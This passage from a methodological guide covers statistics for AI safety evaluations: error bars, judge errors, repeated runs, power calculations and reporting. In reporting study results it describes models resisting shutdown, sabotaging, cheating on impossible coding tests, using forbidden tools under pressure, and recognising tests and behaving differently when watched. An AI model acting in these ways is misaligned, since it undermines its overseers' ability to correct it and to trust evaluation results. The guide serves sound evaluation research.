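Gupta and colleagues tested 16 models for four behaviours: encouraging a user's delusions, carrying out sabotage when instructed, resisting shutdown and favouring their own work. For each model and behaviour, Bloom generated three suites of 100 episodes. The graphs show the average elicitation rate and the standard deviation across the three suites.

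Each suite has new scenarios, conversations and judgments, so this standard deviation reflects more sources of chance than one from replaying a fixed set of scenarios. But it measures how much single suites differ, and is smaller than the 95% margin of error for their average. If the three suites gave rates of 45%, 50% and 55%, the standard deviation would be 5 points, and the 95% t-interval for the average would be 50% ± 12.4 points.

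Three suites are also too few to estimate the standard deviation well. If suite results follow a bell curve, the true value in this example could be anywhere from about 2.6 to 31 points, so very short error bars may be due to chance. With 100 independent scenarios per suite and a true rate of 50%, the standard deviation between suites should be about 5 points. A much smaller observed value is therefore not good evidence that the test is unusually precise.

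If all the scenarios are independent, the evaluator can instead pool the 300 episodes, which gives a margin of at most 5.7 points. In Anthropic's results, Claude Opus 4.1 resisted shutdown in 85% of episodes and Claude Sonnet 4 in 82%. Bloom wrote separate scenarios for each model, so pairing can't narrow the margin for the difference, which is about 6 points. The two models could easily be equally prone to this behaviour. Gemini 2.5 Pro (87%) and Gemini 3 Pro Preview (7%) clearly differ in this test.

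The standard deviation does not reflect any source of error that was the same in all three suites. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote the scenarios, played the user and judged the results each time, so the error bars do not show how much the rates would change if another model took any of these roles.

Gupta and colleagues partly examined this by varying the settings in a test of self-preferential bias on four Claude models. They used Kendall's W, which is 1 if every setting ranks the models in the same order and near 0 if the rankings have nothing in common. It was 0.66 when they varied the number of examples, 0.63 for the length of the conversation and 0.38 for the evaluator model's reasoning effort. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the least biased in nearly every case, but the order of the other three changed, especially with reasoning effort. The test is therefore stronger evidence for which model was least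 biased than for the full ranking.

Bloom can reliably detect large differences. In nine of ten comparisons, it distinguished an ordinary model from a copy instructed to behave oddly. In the tenth, on self-promotion, the researchers read the transcripts and found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as often as the instructed one.

### Scenarios that can go either way

Gupta and colleagues ran each of 50 scenarios five times to find out how much results vary between runs of the same scenario. Scenarios with very high or very low average scores gave similar results each time. Results varied more in scenarios with middling averages, because small differences in the conversation could lead to either a high or a low score.

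Part of this pattern is arithmetic. On a scale from 1 to 10, a scenario can average 10 only if every episode scores 10, which makes the standard deviation zero. With an average of 5.5, the standard deviation can be anything from zero to 4.5. Similarly, the variance of a yes-or-no outcome, p(1 − p), is greatest when p, the probability of a yes, is 0.5.

Replaying scenarios therefore helps most when many of them elicit the behavior in some runs but not others. It can also distinguish agents that have the same elicitation rate. One agent might always resist shutdown in half the scenarios and never in the other half, while another resists half the time in every scenario. Both have a rate of 50%, and evaluators cannot tell them apart unless they run at least some scenarios more than once.

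### Near-duplicate scenarios

Bloom's diversity setting controls what fraction of its scenarios are new ideas. With 50 scenarios and a diversity of 0.2, Bloom generates ten ideas and makes four altered copies of each. An agent that behaves badly in one version of an idea is likely to do so in the others.

Suppose the correlation between variants of the same idea is 0.5. The design effect is then

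1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5 = 3

and the 50 scenarios carry as much information as 50/3, or about 17, independent ones. If the agent misbehaves in 15 of the 50, the elicitation rate is 30%. Treating the scenarios as independent gives a margin of ±13 points, but the correct margin is about ±22.

Writing more variants of each idea adds very little information. With ten ideas and a correlation of 0.5 between results from variants of the same idea, even an unlimited number of variants would provide only as much information as 10/0.5 = 20 independent scenarios. Fifty separate ideas with one scenario each would provide as much as 50. Variants are still useful for testing whether a small change, such as a different name or deadline, affects the agent's behaviour.

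The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption, but an evaluator who records which idea each scenario came from can estimate it or calculate clustered standard errors. This is harder when a model repeats itself without being told to. A request for 100 different scenarios may produce 15 about an employee who discovers fraud, with nothing in the data marking them as related. Bloom has a model rate the diversity of the whole suite from 1 to 10. These ratings followed the diversity setting closely, so they can help detect repetition, but an evaluator can't convert them into a number of independent scenarios.

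### Filtering and checking generated scenarios

Bloom's users do most of the checking by reading sample scenarios and adjusting the settings before a large test. Other test designers check scenarios more systematically.

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) gives an agent two tools for the same task: a safe one that always returns an error and a forbidden one that works. Messages then put the agent under increasing pressure, for example from a deadline. The score is the share of scenarios in which the agent uses the forbidden tool at any point.

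People chose the risk area, workplace, role and dangerous capability for each scenario. Language models then wrote the scenario in five steps: the situation, the tools and data, the rules, the task message and the pressure messages. After each step, ordinary code and a language model checked the result, and the software rewrote anything that failed. One program checked that the agent could collect all the information the safe tool required. 54 reviewers then examined the full set, and Sehwag and colleagues removed the scenarios that reviewers found incoherent.

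Such checks can remove broken scenarios, but they cannot determine how obvious the danger should be. When the researchers gave the forbidden tool a harmless-sounding name without changing its function or the warnings about it, the score of OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 15.8% to 59.3%. This 43.5-point increase is far larger than the standard error from sampling the 979 scenarios, which is at most about 1.6 points if the scenarios are independent.

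The benchmark's 5,874 tasks consist of 979 scenarios, each presented under six kinds of pressure. If the correlation between results on tasks that share a scenario were 0.5, the full set would provide about as much information as 1,700 independent tasks. Reusing the scenarios does make it easier to compare the kinds of pressure.

*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) starts from more human-written text. For each of 16 types of risk, experts wrote seven complete scenarios, and GPT-5.4 used them to write 100 more. Claude Opus 4.7 scored these candidates, and a selection procedure kept 60 while limiting how many had similar subjects or tools. With the experts' seven, that makes 67 scenarios for each type and 1,072 in total.

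Two annotators then checked 160 of the generated scenarios, ten for each risk type. They rated how well each scenario matched its risk type, how realistic it was and how suitable its tools were. An annotator passed a scenario if they rated it at least 3 out of 5 on all three. Of the 320 verdicts, 307 were passes (95.9%), and the annotators gave the same verdict on 147 of the 160 scenarios (91.9%).

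The annotators' agreement suggests that most scenarios are acceptable, but does not show that they could reliably identify bad ones. They gave 13 failing verdicts and disagreed on 13 scenarios, so they never both failed the same scenario. Two people who each passed about 96% of scenarios at random would also agree about 92% of the time. Jia and colleagues took the scenarios in the order they came out of the filter instead of drawing them at random. If the filter put the best ones first, the remaining scenarios are worse than the sample.

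In Petri, a tool that Anthropic released before Bloom, people write short instructions and an auditor model turns each one into a conversation with the tested model. In Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), a second model checks each of the auditor's turns and has the auditor rewrite any that seem unrealistic. The developers also read transcripts, then revised the instructions that had led to implausible situations.

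Two auditors each ran all 181 instructions once on every tested model, and three judges scored each transcript, giving 1,086 scores per model. If the six scores for each instruction were nearly the same, a confidence interval that treated all 1,086 as independent would be about 2.4 times too narrow. Anthropic also warns that the absolute scores depend on how many of the instructions could elicit a given behaviour, which is "largely arbitrary", so the scores are mainly useful for comparing models.

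| Test | Source of the scenarios | Filtering | Human checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom | A model, from a description of the behaviour | Optional, using the judge's ratings of realism and validity | Users read samples |
| PropensityBench | Models, from combinations chosen by people | Code and a model, after each of five steps | 54 reviewers, full set |
| ForesightSafety-SAGE | Experts wrote 7 per risk type, and a model wrote 100 more | A model's scores and selection rules kept 60 | Two annotators, 160 scenarios |
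| Petri 2.0 | People wrote 181 instructions, and a model improvises the rest | A model checks each auditor turn | Developers read transcripts and revised instructions |

### Errors in the judge's verdicts

A good scenario can still produce a wrong result if the judge mislabels the transcript. Jia and colleagues had two people label each of 160 transcripts as safe or unsafe without seeing the verdict of the main judge, GPT-5.4. The two people agreed on 80.0% of the transcripts. The judge's label matched an individual person's label 78.1% of the time, about as often as the two people's labels matched each other. When both people gave the same label, the judge's label matched it 85.2% of the time.

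The effect of such errors depends on how common harm is. Suppose a judge mislabels 15% of safe episodes and 15% of unsafe ones. If an agent does harm in half its episodes, the errors cancel out and the measured rate is still 50%. If it does harm in 10%, the measured rate is

0.10 × 0.85 + 0.90 × 0.15 = 22%

so the agent looks more than twice as dangerous as it is. The actual judges must make fewer false alarms than this with some agents, because on average they labelled less than 10% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's episodes unsafe. Their error rate may therefore vary between agents, which would also distort comparisons.

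Jia and colleagues also report the share of episodes in which the agent calls a tool that the scenario marks as unsafe, a measure that requires no judge. It agreed with the judges' verdicts in 81% to 85% of cases. Counting tool calls is more objective, but it misses harm that an agent does in other ways, such as by failing to report a problem to its supervisor.

The number of turns allowed in each episode also affects the unsafe rate. When Jia and colleagues raised the limit from four turns to ten in 180 scenarios, the rate rose from 43.3% to 49.4%. In scenarios about errors that build up over many steps, it rose from 62.9% to 80.0%, though there were only 35 of these.

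### Repeated runs on the same tasks

In all the tests described so far, the agent's own behaviour varies by chance, and the largest measurement of this variation comes from programming. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested three language models with each of two scaffolds at two temperatures. Temperature controls how randomly a model selects its next token, a word or part of a word. Each of the 12 configurations attempted the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

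The highest and lowest scores of the ten runs in each configuration differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Most reports on coding agents give the score of a single run, which could have fallen anywhere in that range. A range tends to widen as more runs are added, so the standard deviation is a better guide to the typical error. It was between 0.7 and 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5.

Scores varied even at temperature 0, where a model should always choose the most probable token and so repeat itself exactly. Qwen3-32B with one of the scaffolds solved between 19.8% and 25.2% of the tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues attribute the variation to rounding errors and to the way servers group and divide calculations, which can change which token the model chooses when two are almost equally probable.

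Once two attempts differ by a single token, everything after it can differ too. With DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B trained for programming, half the pairs of attempts had diverged by the fifth token at temperature 1 and by the 56th at temperature 0. In one example with Qwen3-32B, two attempts at the same task were identical for 93 tokens. In one attempt, the model then searched a single file and later put its fix in the wrong place, while in the other it searched the whole folder and solved the task.

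Temperature 0 did not remove the noise, and it sometimes changed what the test measured. With one scaffold, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature 0. This resembles the difference between sampled and greedy actions in Procgen.

All ten runs used the same 500 tasks, so the spread between runs doesn't include the uncertainty from the choice of tasks. With the other scaffold, DeepSWE-preview averaged 34.4% at temperature 1, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. As an estimate of performance on similar tasks in general, a single run would have a standard error of about 2.1 points. Averaging the ten runs would reduce it only to about 1.6 points.

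The study measured coding success, not safety, so its figures do not apply directly to rates of unsafe behavior. If an agent does harm in 2% of episodes, its measured rate over 500 scenarios would vary between runs with a standard deviation of at most about 0.6 points. This spread is smaller than in the coding results, but it is almost a third of the rate. Safety tests also often rely on a judge model, whereas SWE-bench Verified checks the agent's code with automated tests.

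Repeated attempts reveal outcomes that a single attempt misses, as with Llama-3.1-8B's rare harmful answers. In the configuration where DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of the tasks on average, it solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts.

### Tests that the model recognises

A model that recognises a test may not behave as it would with real users. It could be more careful because someone is watching, or less careful because its actions have no real consequences.

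Suppose an agent recognises 80% of scenarios as tests and does no harm in them. In the other 20%, and in similar situations in deployment, it does harm 10% of the time. The expected unsafe rate is then 2% in the test and 10% in deployment. Increasing the number of scenarios from 200 to 20,000 reduces the standard error from 1 percentage point to 0.1, but the estimate is still close to 2%.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well models can tell tests from real use. They showed 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which kind each one was. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would score 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google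 scored higher than that company's older ones.

This shows what models can detect when asked, but not how often they consider unprompted whether they are being tested, or act on that suspicion. The result also depends on which model produced the real-use transcripts. In a separate experiment with six models, that factor explained 11.25% of the variance in the answers. Transcripts from Claude Opus 4.5 looked the most like real use to every model. The mix of transcripts can also change which model seems best at spotting tests.

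Searching transcripts for remarks about being tested will miss many cases in which a model recognizes a test. *Evaluation Awareness*, an analysis by the think tank IAPS, cites UK AI Security Institute tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but said so in only 2.3% of interactions.

Models that recognise a test do not always behave well. In Bloom's four main tests, only Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4 repeatedly wrote that they were being tested. The three Claude models had elicitation rates near zero for encouraging delusions and for sabotage, so some of their good results might come from recognising the test. But Grok 4's rates on the four behaviours ranged from 43% to 70%.

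The effect may depend on what the model thinks the test is for. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal: Capabilities Framing Predicts Compliance* (2026) uses "capabilities framing" for a model's belief that the test is about its abilities. The paper recommends reporting different beliefs about a test's purpose separately instead of giving one overall rate of awareness. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared six ways of measuring awareness in open models and found that their results were barely correlated. It recommends varying test templates and including versions rewritten to look like real use.

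Making scenarios more realistic can reduce the problem. In Anthropic's tests of Petri 2.0, revised instructions and the realism check together reduced remarks about being tested by a median of 47.3% for Claude models. Several models also took fewer drastic actions that nobody had requested. After reading the transcripts, the developers concluded that this was probably because some models had missed opportunities to misbehave that had become less obvious. A lower rate of misbehaviour after such a change therefore does not necessarily mean that a model is safer.

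Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave Petri's auditor real system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives), tool definitions and code. A judge saw each test transcript beside a real one and had to pick out the test. It chose wrongly 4.6% of the time without these resources and 32.8% with them. A judge that couldn't tell the transcripts apart would be wrong 50% of the time. According to Anthropic, version 3 of Petri has an add-on called Dish that runs tests with a model's real system prompt and scaffold. This version also integrates Bloom, and Meridian Labs, an independent nonprofit, now develops Petri.

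Some scenarios look like tests regardless of their setting. Kissane and colleagues tested whether a model would prevent its own shutdown. The rate at which it did so was near zero when they only used real resources, 15.0% when they only rewrote the scenario, and 19.3% when they did both.

In the coding tests, the agent had to fix a program without changing an impossible test. Greater realism did not significantly change how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 cheated. But each condition had only 50 episodes, ten for each of five scenarios. Even if all 50 were independent, the margin of error for a difference between two rates near 50% would be about 20 percentage points, so the experiment could have missed a considerable effect.

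## Choosing the number of runs, levels and episodes

With 50 episodes per condition, the experiment on cheating was likely to miss a moderate effect, and its designers could have calculated this beforehand. The usual procedure is to state the claim and the smallest difference that matters, run a pilot, estimate the variance components, and calculate the power of several designs. The evaluator then divides the budget among runs, levels and episodes, and commits to an analysis before the main test.

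### The smallest difference that matters

The evaluator first decides whether the claim is about a training method or one finished agent, because only a claim about a method needs new training runs. The evaluator then identifies the smallest difference in the unsafe rate that would change a decision. A fall from 10% to 5% might justify a slower training method, while a fall to 9.5% might not. Detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times as much data.

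The difference seen in a pilot is a poor basis for choosing the number of runs. Teams tend to continue when a pilot looks promising, so the difference they plan for is partly luck. In an example from *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026), two language models differed by 0.46 percentage points on 10,042 questions, with a borderline p-value of 0.049. Reliably detecting a true difference of that size would take about twice as many questions.

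### What a pilot can estimate

A pilot in which a few agents from each method play the same levels at least twice is enough to estimate all four variance components. The estimate of the run component is usually the least certain. For example, if five pilot agents have unsafe rates with a standard deviation of 4 points, and agents' rates follow a bell curve, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation is 2.4 to 11.5 points.

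*Agentic RAG Evaluation* (Ning, Li and Kong, 2026) tested how well a pilot predicts the precision of a larger study. It compared a language-model agent that planned four web searches in advance with one that used earlier results to plan later searches. A pilot with 96 questions and two search attempts per question predicted the standard errors of three larger designs to within 4%. A simpler forecast, which assumed only that the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions, was accurate to within 3.5%.

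The pilot was less reliable for estimating how much of the variance came from each source. On one set of 48 questions, with two search attempts per question, questions accounted for an estimated 69.5% of the variance and search attempts for 16.5%. With five attempts, the estimates were 31.6% and 55.0%. A small pilot may therefore predict the total error well but be a poor guide to whether more questions or more attempts would reduce it.

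When there is no pilot data for comparing two language models on the same questions, Wang's rule of thumb is that the variance of the difference on one question is about p(1 − p), where p is the success rate of one of the models. Wang derived this from tests of correctness, so it may not hold for tests of harm.

### Calculating power

Power is the probability that a study detects a difference of a given size if the difference exists. For a true difference δ and the usual 5% significance level, it is approximately

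power = Φ(|δ|/SE − 1.96)

where SE is the standard error of the measured difference and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Power reaches 80% when the difference is 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Detecting a fall from 10% to 5% with 80% power therefore requires a standard error of 5/2.80, or about 1.8 points.

### Testing both methods on the same levels

If each method has its own test levels, one method may get easier levels by chance. Testing both on the same levels removes much of this error, because shared level difficulty cancels in the difference, as it does when comparing two agents. For any two measurements A and B,

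Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B)

The covariance, Cov(A, B), is positive when the two tend to be high or low together. If both methods have the same variance components, the earlier formula for one method becomes

Var(difference) = 2σ²run/R + 2(1 − κ)σ²level/L + 2σ²run×level/(RL) + 2σ²episode/(RLE)

κ is the correlation between the two methods' level effects. It is 1 if every level raises or lowers both unsafe rates by the same amount, and 0 if knowing which levels are dangerous for one method doesn't help predict which are dangerous for the other. It is also 0 if the methods are tested on separate levels. Sharing levels does not reduce the run term. Using the same training seeds for both methods is unlikely to reduce it much either, since Agarwal and colleagues found that even the same algorithm's scores were only weakly correlated when they reran it with the same seeds.

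In 40 comparisons from a public leaderboard, Kotawala found that pairing reduced the number of questions needed by a median factor of 2.15 (range 1.33 to 5.39). *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) also found that unpaired designs had higher variance in nearly all cases. However, the gain does not always change the conclusions. Mandujano Reyes (2026) compared six language models on 1,497 questions in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*. Pairing reduced the standard error of a difference from about 1.6 points to 1.3, but five of the 15 comparisons were significant with or without pairing.

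#### From 28% power to 81%

The table applies the formula to the components from the earlier worked example: 0.0016 for runs, 0.0300 for levels, 0.0084 for their interaction and 0.0500 for episodes. It assumes κ is 0.8 on shared levels. Power is the probability of detecting a fall from 10% to 5%.

| Runs per method | Levels | Episodes per level | Standard error | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 separate | 10 | 3.6 points | 28% |
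| 5 | 100 shared | 10 | 2.9 points | 42% |
| 5 | 1,000 shared | 1 | 2.6 points | 49% |
| 15 | 200 separate | 1 | 2.4 points | 57% |
| 15 | 200 shared | 1 | 1.8 points | 81% |

The design in the first row would miss the improvement nearly three times in four. Sharing the levels requires no extra runs or episodes and raises power to 42%. Spreading the same 5,000 episodes per method over 1,000 levels raises it slightly further, but with five runs, differences between agents keep the standard error above 2.5 points. The last design uses three times as many training runs and only 3,000 test episodes per method.

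These figures are slightly pessimistic because a method with a 5% unsafe rate would normally have smaller variance components than one with 10%. But they are also optimistic, because the multiplier of 1.96 is correct only if the variance is known exactly. With 15 runs per method, a cautious correction is to use the t-multiplier for 28 degrees of freedom (the total number of runs minus two), which is 2.05. This lowers power from 81% to about 78%, and a sixteenth run per method brings it back to 80%.

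Uncertainty in the pilot's estimate matters much more. If the pilot estimated the standard deviation between runs at 4 points from five agents, an 80% upper confidence limit for the true value is 6.2 points. Planning for that value would take 33 runs per method instead of 15. An evaluator without the resources for 33 runs could train more pilot agents before choosing a design.

#### Two finished agents

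There is no run term when the comparison is between two finished agents, such as two language models. If each agent tries each of n levels once, the required number of levels is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ²D/δ²

where σ²D is the variance of the difference on one level. For outcomes that are either harmful or not, σ²D is the share of levels on which exactly one agent does harm, minus δ². Suppose the agents' unsafe rates are 10% and 5%, and their outcomes have a correlation of 0.3. Exactly one of them then does harm on about 10.1% of levels, and the test needs 309 shared levels. With separate levels, it would need 432 for each agent.

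Miller extends this formula to repeated attempts by dividing each agent's episode variance by its number of attempts per level.

Standard software can lead users to underestimate how many questions a paired test needs. Kotawala calculates that a paired test needs 1,028 questions for success rates of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.3. Three common formulas or calculators give 736 per model for an unpaired test. A user who multiplies this by 1 − 0.3 to allow for pairing gets 515, half the correct number, because the variance in the calculation covers only one of the two models.

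### Dividing the budget

#### The best number of episodes per level

Suppose one agent plays L levels E times each. Making a level costs c_level and running an episode costs c_episode. The variance of the measured unsafe rate and the total cost are

variance = (σ²level + σ²episode/E)/L

cost = L × (c_level + E × c_episode)

Multiplying the two removes L, so the best E is the one that minimises the product for any budget. As E grows, the product gains σ²level × c_episode per extra episode and loses σ²episode × c_level/E². Setting these equal gives

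E = √[(c_level/c_episode) × (σ²episode/σ²level)]

For one agent, σ²level includes the interaction component, so it is 0.0384 in the worked example. If generating a game level takes a thousandth of the resources needed to run an episode, the formula gives 0.04 episodes per level. The evaluator can't run less than one episode on a level, so the best choice is to play each level once and generate as many levels as possible.

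Scenarios that take a language model many steps to write can cost far more than an episode. *AutoEnv* reports an average cost of $4.12 per environment. If an episode costs 5 cents and the variance components are the same as before, the best number of episodes per environment is about 10. Running 5 or 20 instead would increase the variance by only about 5% for the same budget, but running just one would increase it by 84%.

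The $4.12 pays for a set of rules with its own level generator. Further levels cost little once the generator exists, so the ten episodes should use ten different levels. The 36 environments in the published collection have 358 checked levels in total, or about ten each. The average cost appears to cover all 100 themes that the system attempted, of which 65 passed every check. If so, each usable environment costs about $6.34, and the best number of episodes is about 13.

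#### More questions or more repeats

Ning and colleagues tested three ways of using about 34 million tokens. Here, an answer means one reading of the documents that a search found.

| Questions | Searches per question | Answers per search | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 446 | 2 | 1 | 1.03 points |
| 298 | 3 | 1 | 1.18 points |
| 174 | 2 | 5 | 1.54 points |

The design with the most questions was the most precise, with a standard error a third smaller than that of the design with five answers per search. But it made 5,435 search requests, compared with 2,128 for the other design. When Ning and colleagues counted fees instead of tokens, they could no longer tell which of the two gave better value. An evaluator should therefore compare designs by the resource that limits the study, whether that is money, computing time or human review.

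A new question reduces both the noise from repeated answers and the noise from the choice of questions, while a repeat reduces only the first. Adding questions can therefore be the better choice even though Wang found that noise from repeated answers is usually the larger of the two in paired comparisons. Mustahsan and colleagues accordingly recommend adding attempts only after all available questions have been used.

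In Miller's example of a test with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten reduces the smallest difference that the test can detect with 80% power from 13.2 points to 7.5. By the same formula, collecting one answer to each of 1,980 different questions would reduce it to 4.2 points.

#### More runs or more levels

Training usually takes much longer than testing. Suppose a training run takes two hours, as in the HASARD experiments, and a test episode takes one second. Comparing two methods with 16 runs each on 200 shared levels would take about 66 hours. Using 12 runs each on 1,000 shared levels would take about 55 hours, and both designs would give 80% power. Adding more levels would save little further time, because the evaluator would still need at least 11 runs per method even with unlimited levels.

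#### Uneven allocation

Evaluators can also give some levels more episodes than others. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) runs a pilot on every task, then divides the remaining attempts in proportion to each task's estimated standard deviation, √(p(1 − p)). A level where the agent does harm in half its episodes would get about five times as many episodes as one where it does harm in 1% of them. The pilot results can count towards the final estimate without biasing it if the evaluator fixes their weight in advance. This procedure reduces the noise from repeated episodes but not from the choice of levels.

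*Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (2026) instead directs trials towards scenarios where failure is likely and would have a high impact. In a replay of recorded trials from 70 airline customer-service scenarios, the method used 50 trials to find 86% of the impact-weighted failures that a perfect search could have found. Spreading the trials evenly found 25%. Like other targeted searches, this method finds failures but does not estimate the unsafe rate.

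### Fixing the analysis before the main test

Before the main test, the evaluator should write down the main measure, the levels, the action rule, the number of runs, the statistical test and the treatment of crashed runs. Otherwise, the evaluator can easily try several reasonable analyses and keep the one with the clearest result. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026) finds that the number of tasks required depends on how researchers define the decision and group the tasks, and recommends settling both beforehand.

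Tuning should be finished before the comparison begins. Patterson and colleagues recommend first choosing each algorithm's settings, then comparing the tuned versions in a new experiment. Reusing the best tuning runs in the comparison would favour whichever method had the luckiest runs.

Trying out the whole procedure can reveal mistakes in it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) compares two samples from the same model, which have no true difference between them. It adapts a method from an earlier study by Kaplan, which also used positive controls, cases with a known difference that the test should detect. A safety evaluator could compare an agent with itself, and then with a copy deliberately made less safe.

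### Showing that a method is no less safe

Developers often want to show that a change to an agent, such as making it faster, has not made it more dangerous. As with the SARL results, finding no clear difference is not enough to show this. A non-inferiority test starts from the assumption that the new version's unsafe rate is higher by at least a chosen margin. The developer can reject this assumption only if the upper confidence limit for the increase is below the margin.

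Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues (2026), in *SafeStart*, used this design to test a fix for a method of speeding up language models. The method had made three models more willing to answer harmful requests. The researchers compared each model with its original version on the same 889 new requests, with a margin of 3 percentage points and an analysis they had settled before generating the answers. The share of harmful answers rose by 5.8 to 21.4 points without the fix and by 0.6 to 2.6 points with it. With the fix, two of the three models passed.

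All three increases were below 3 points, but the test also depends on the confidence limit. If 10% of the requests had changed from safe to harmful or the reverse, the standard error would be about 1.1 points. A one-sided 95% limit would then exclude a 3-point increase only if the measured increase were below about 1.3 points.

The margin also needs a justification. In a related experiment with 472 requests, Potraghloo and colleagues reran the original models with the requests in a different order, and the harmful share changed by up to 2.75 percentage points. A margin much smaller than 3 points would therefore have been hard to test without more data. But for an agent with an unsafe rate of 2%, a 3-point margin would allow the rate to more than double. If each new version is allowed to be slightly less safe than the last, these losses can also add up over repeated tests, so it is better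 to compare every version with the original.

Claims about a training method require many runs when the margin is small. With the components from the worked example and 1,000 shared levels, excluding an increase of 2 points with 80% power takes about 63 runs per method, assuming the two methods are equally safe.

A bad test makes non-inferiority easier to show. If the levels contain few hazards, or both agents recognise the test and behave well, their rates of unsafe behaviour will be similar even if they would differ in deployment. Researchers can check for this with a positive control, an agent known to be less safe. If the test cannot detect that this agent is less safe, it is not good evidence that another agent is equally safe.

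### Testing several measures

Each extra measure or comparison adds another chance of a false positive. Mandujano Reyes simulated four equally good language models and compared every pair. At the 5% level, at least one of the six comparisons was significant in 19.2% of simulations. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests, reduced this to 4.2%. In the comparison of six real models, three of the five significant differences remained significant after correction.

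Holm's method gives the same protection as Bonferroni's and misses fewer real differences. The evaluator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares them in turn with 0.05/m, 0.05/(m − 1) and so on, where m is the number of tests, stopping at the first p-value above its limit. Suppose a safety method improves four measures, with p-values of 0.011, 0.015, 0.030 and 0.200. The limits are 0.0125, 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05, so the first two improvements are significant. Bonferroni's method would accept only the first. The software library *evalci* (2026) applies Holm's method to all pairs of models, including those a user might prefer not to report.

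Correcting for multiple comparisons reduces statistical power. In the worked example, a Bonferroni correction for four measures would raise the number of runs needed per method from 15 to about 23. The evaluator can avoid these extra runs by naming one main measure in advance and treating the others as exploratory.

The right correction also depends on the claim. If a developer claims that an agent is no less safe on any of four measures, the agent has to pass all four tests, so testing more measures makes a false claim less likely and no correction is necessary. But requiring four passes lowers the power. If the tests are independent and each has 80% power, an agent that is equally safe on every measure will pass all four only 41% of the time. When evaluators are looking for signs of danger, a strict correction can hide a real problem, while a false alarm may only mean running another test.

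### Stopping early

Evaluators often check results as they come in and stop once a difference is significant, which produces too many false positives. If two methods are equally safe and the evaluator checks at five evenly spaced points, the chance of finding a significant difference at least once is about 14%, compared with 5% for a single check. With ten checks it is about 19%.

One solution is to plan the checks in advance and use a stricter p-value limit at each. With three evenly spaced checks, requiring a p-value below 0.022 at each keeps the overall false-positive rate at 5%. In the worked example, the evaluator might check after 6, 12 and 18 runs per method instead of once after 15. If the unsafe rate really falls from 10% to 5%, the study would end after six runs about a quarter of the time. A difference that ends a study early tends to be an overestimate, because the study stops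 when luck has made the difference look large.

Other methods, called "anytime-valid" tests, let evaluators check results after every episode without fixing the number of episodes in advance. They suit leaderboards that grow continuously, but they require stronger evidence. In Kotawala's analysis, the threshold for a significant result roughly doubled.

### The objection that large studies cost too much

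The designs above need more runs than most published studies use. Jordan and colleagues argue that reliable benchmarks often require too much computation, since identifying the best of several algorithms can take hundreds or thousands of seeds per environment. That is a good reason to ask narrower questions. In their experiments, the best algorithm was easier to identify among fewer algorithms, unless another was nearly as good.

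Large effects also take far fewer runs to detect than small ones. Bjarnason and colleagues calculated how many times evaluators would need to run each coding agent on the same 500 tasks, using the median variation in their data. Detecting a difference of 1 point with 80% power takes 36 runs per agent, while 2 points takes nine and 5 points takes two. These numbers treat the tasks as fixed, so a claim about other tasks would need more tasks as well.

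Small studies can miss real effects and exaggerate the ones they detect. In the five-run design with 28% power, a measured fall has to exceed about 7 points to be significant. If the true fall is 5 points, every significant result in the right direction will overstate it by at least 40%. As a result, developers could adopt a method that is much less effective than they believe, or abandon a good one.

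An evaluator limited to five runs per method can still calculate the smallest difference the study could detect. With 100 separate levels, the formula gives about 10 points, which equals the entire original unsafe rate. The true figure is somewhat smaller, because a method that nearly eliminates harm also has little variance. Even so, the study could detect only a very large improvement, and a non-significant result would be almost no evidence against the method.

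If researchers can do only one full training run, Jordan and colleagues suggest studying what a change does during training. Researchers can save the agent partway through, train it briefly with one setting, then return to the saved version and do the same with another. A safety researcher could do this with and without a penalty for side effects. The two copies share their early history, which removes much of the variation between runs, but the result applies only to agents with that history.

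## What a safety report should state

Readers can allow for the limits of a small study only if they know how the evaluator carried it out. Suppose a reinforcement-learning paper summarises its results as "our method halves unsafe behaviour (3 seeds, 100 levels)". Readers can't tell from this summary whether the improvement was luck, whether the agents did anything useful, or which levels the result applies to.

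### The items a reader needs

The table lists the information needed to check the claim, what the sentence provides, and the error that each item can expose.

| Item | In the claim | Error it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Target of inference: which agents and levels the conclusion covers | "Our method", on unspecified levels | A result for a few agents on 100 levels presented as a result for the method on all levels |
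| Generator version, settings and filters | Missing | Levels that are unusually easy or have few hazards |
| Level seeds for training and testing | Only the number of levels | Test levels that were also training levels, or easier levels for one method |
| Training seeds, and the rule for selecting agents | "3 seeds", which could be three rounds of testing | Too few training runs, or only the best agents reported |
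| Numbers of runs, levels and episodes per level | Episodes missing | Repeats counted as independent evidence |
| Action rule (for language models, also temperature and scaffold) | Missing | A difference that depends on how the agents select actions |
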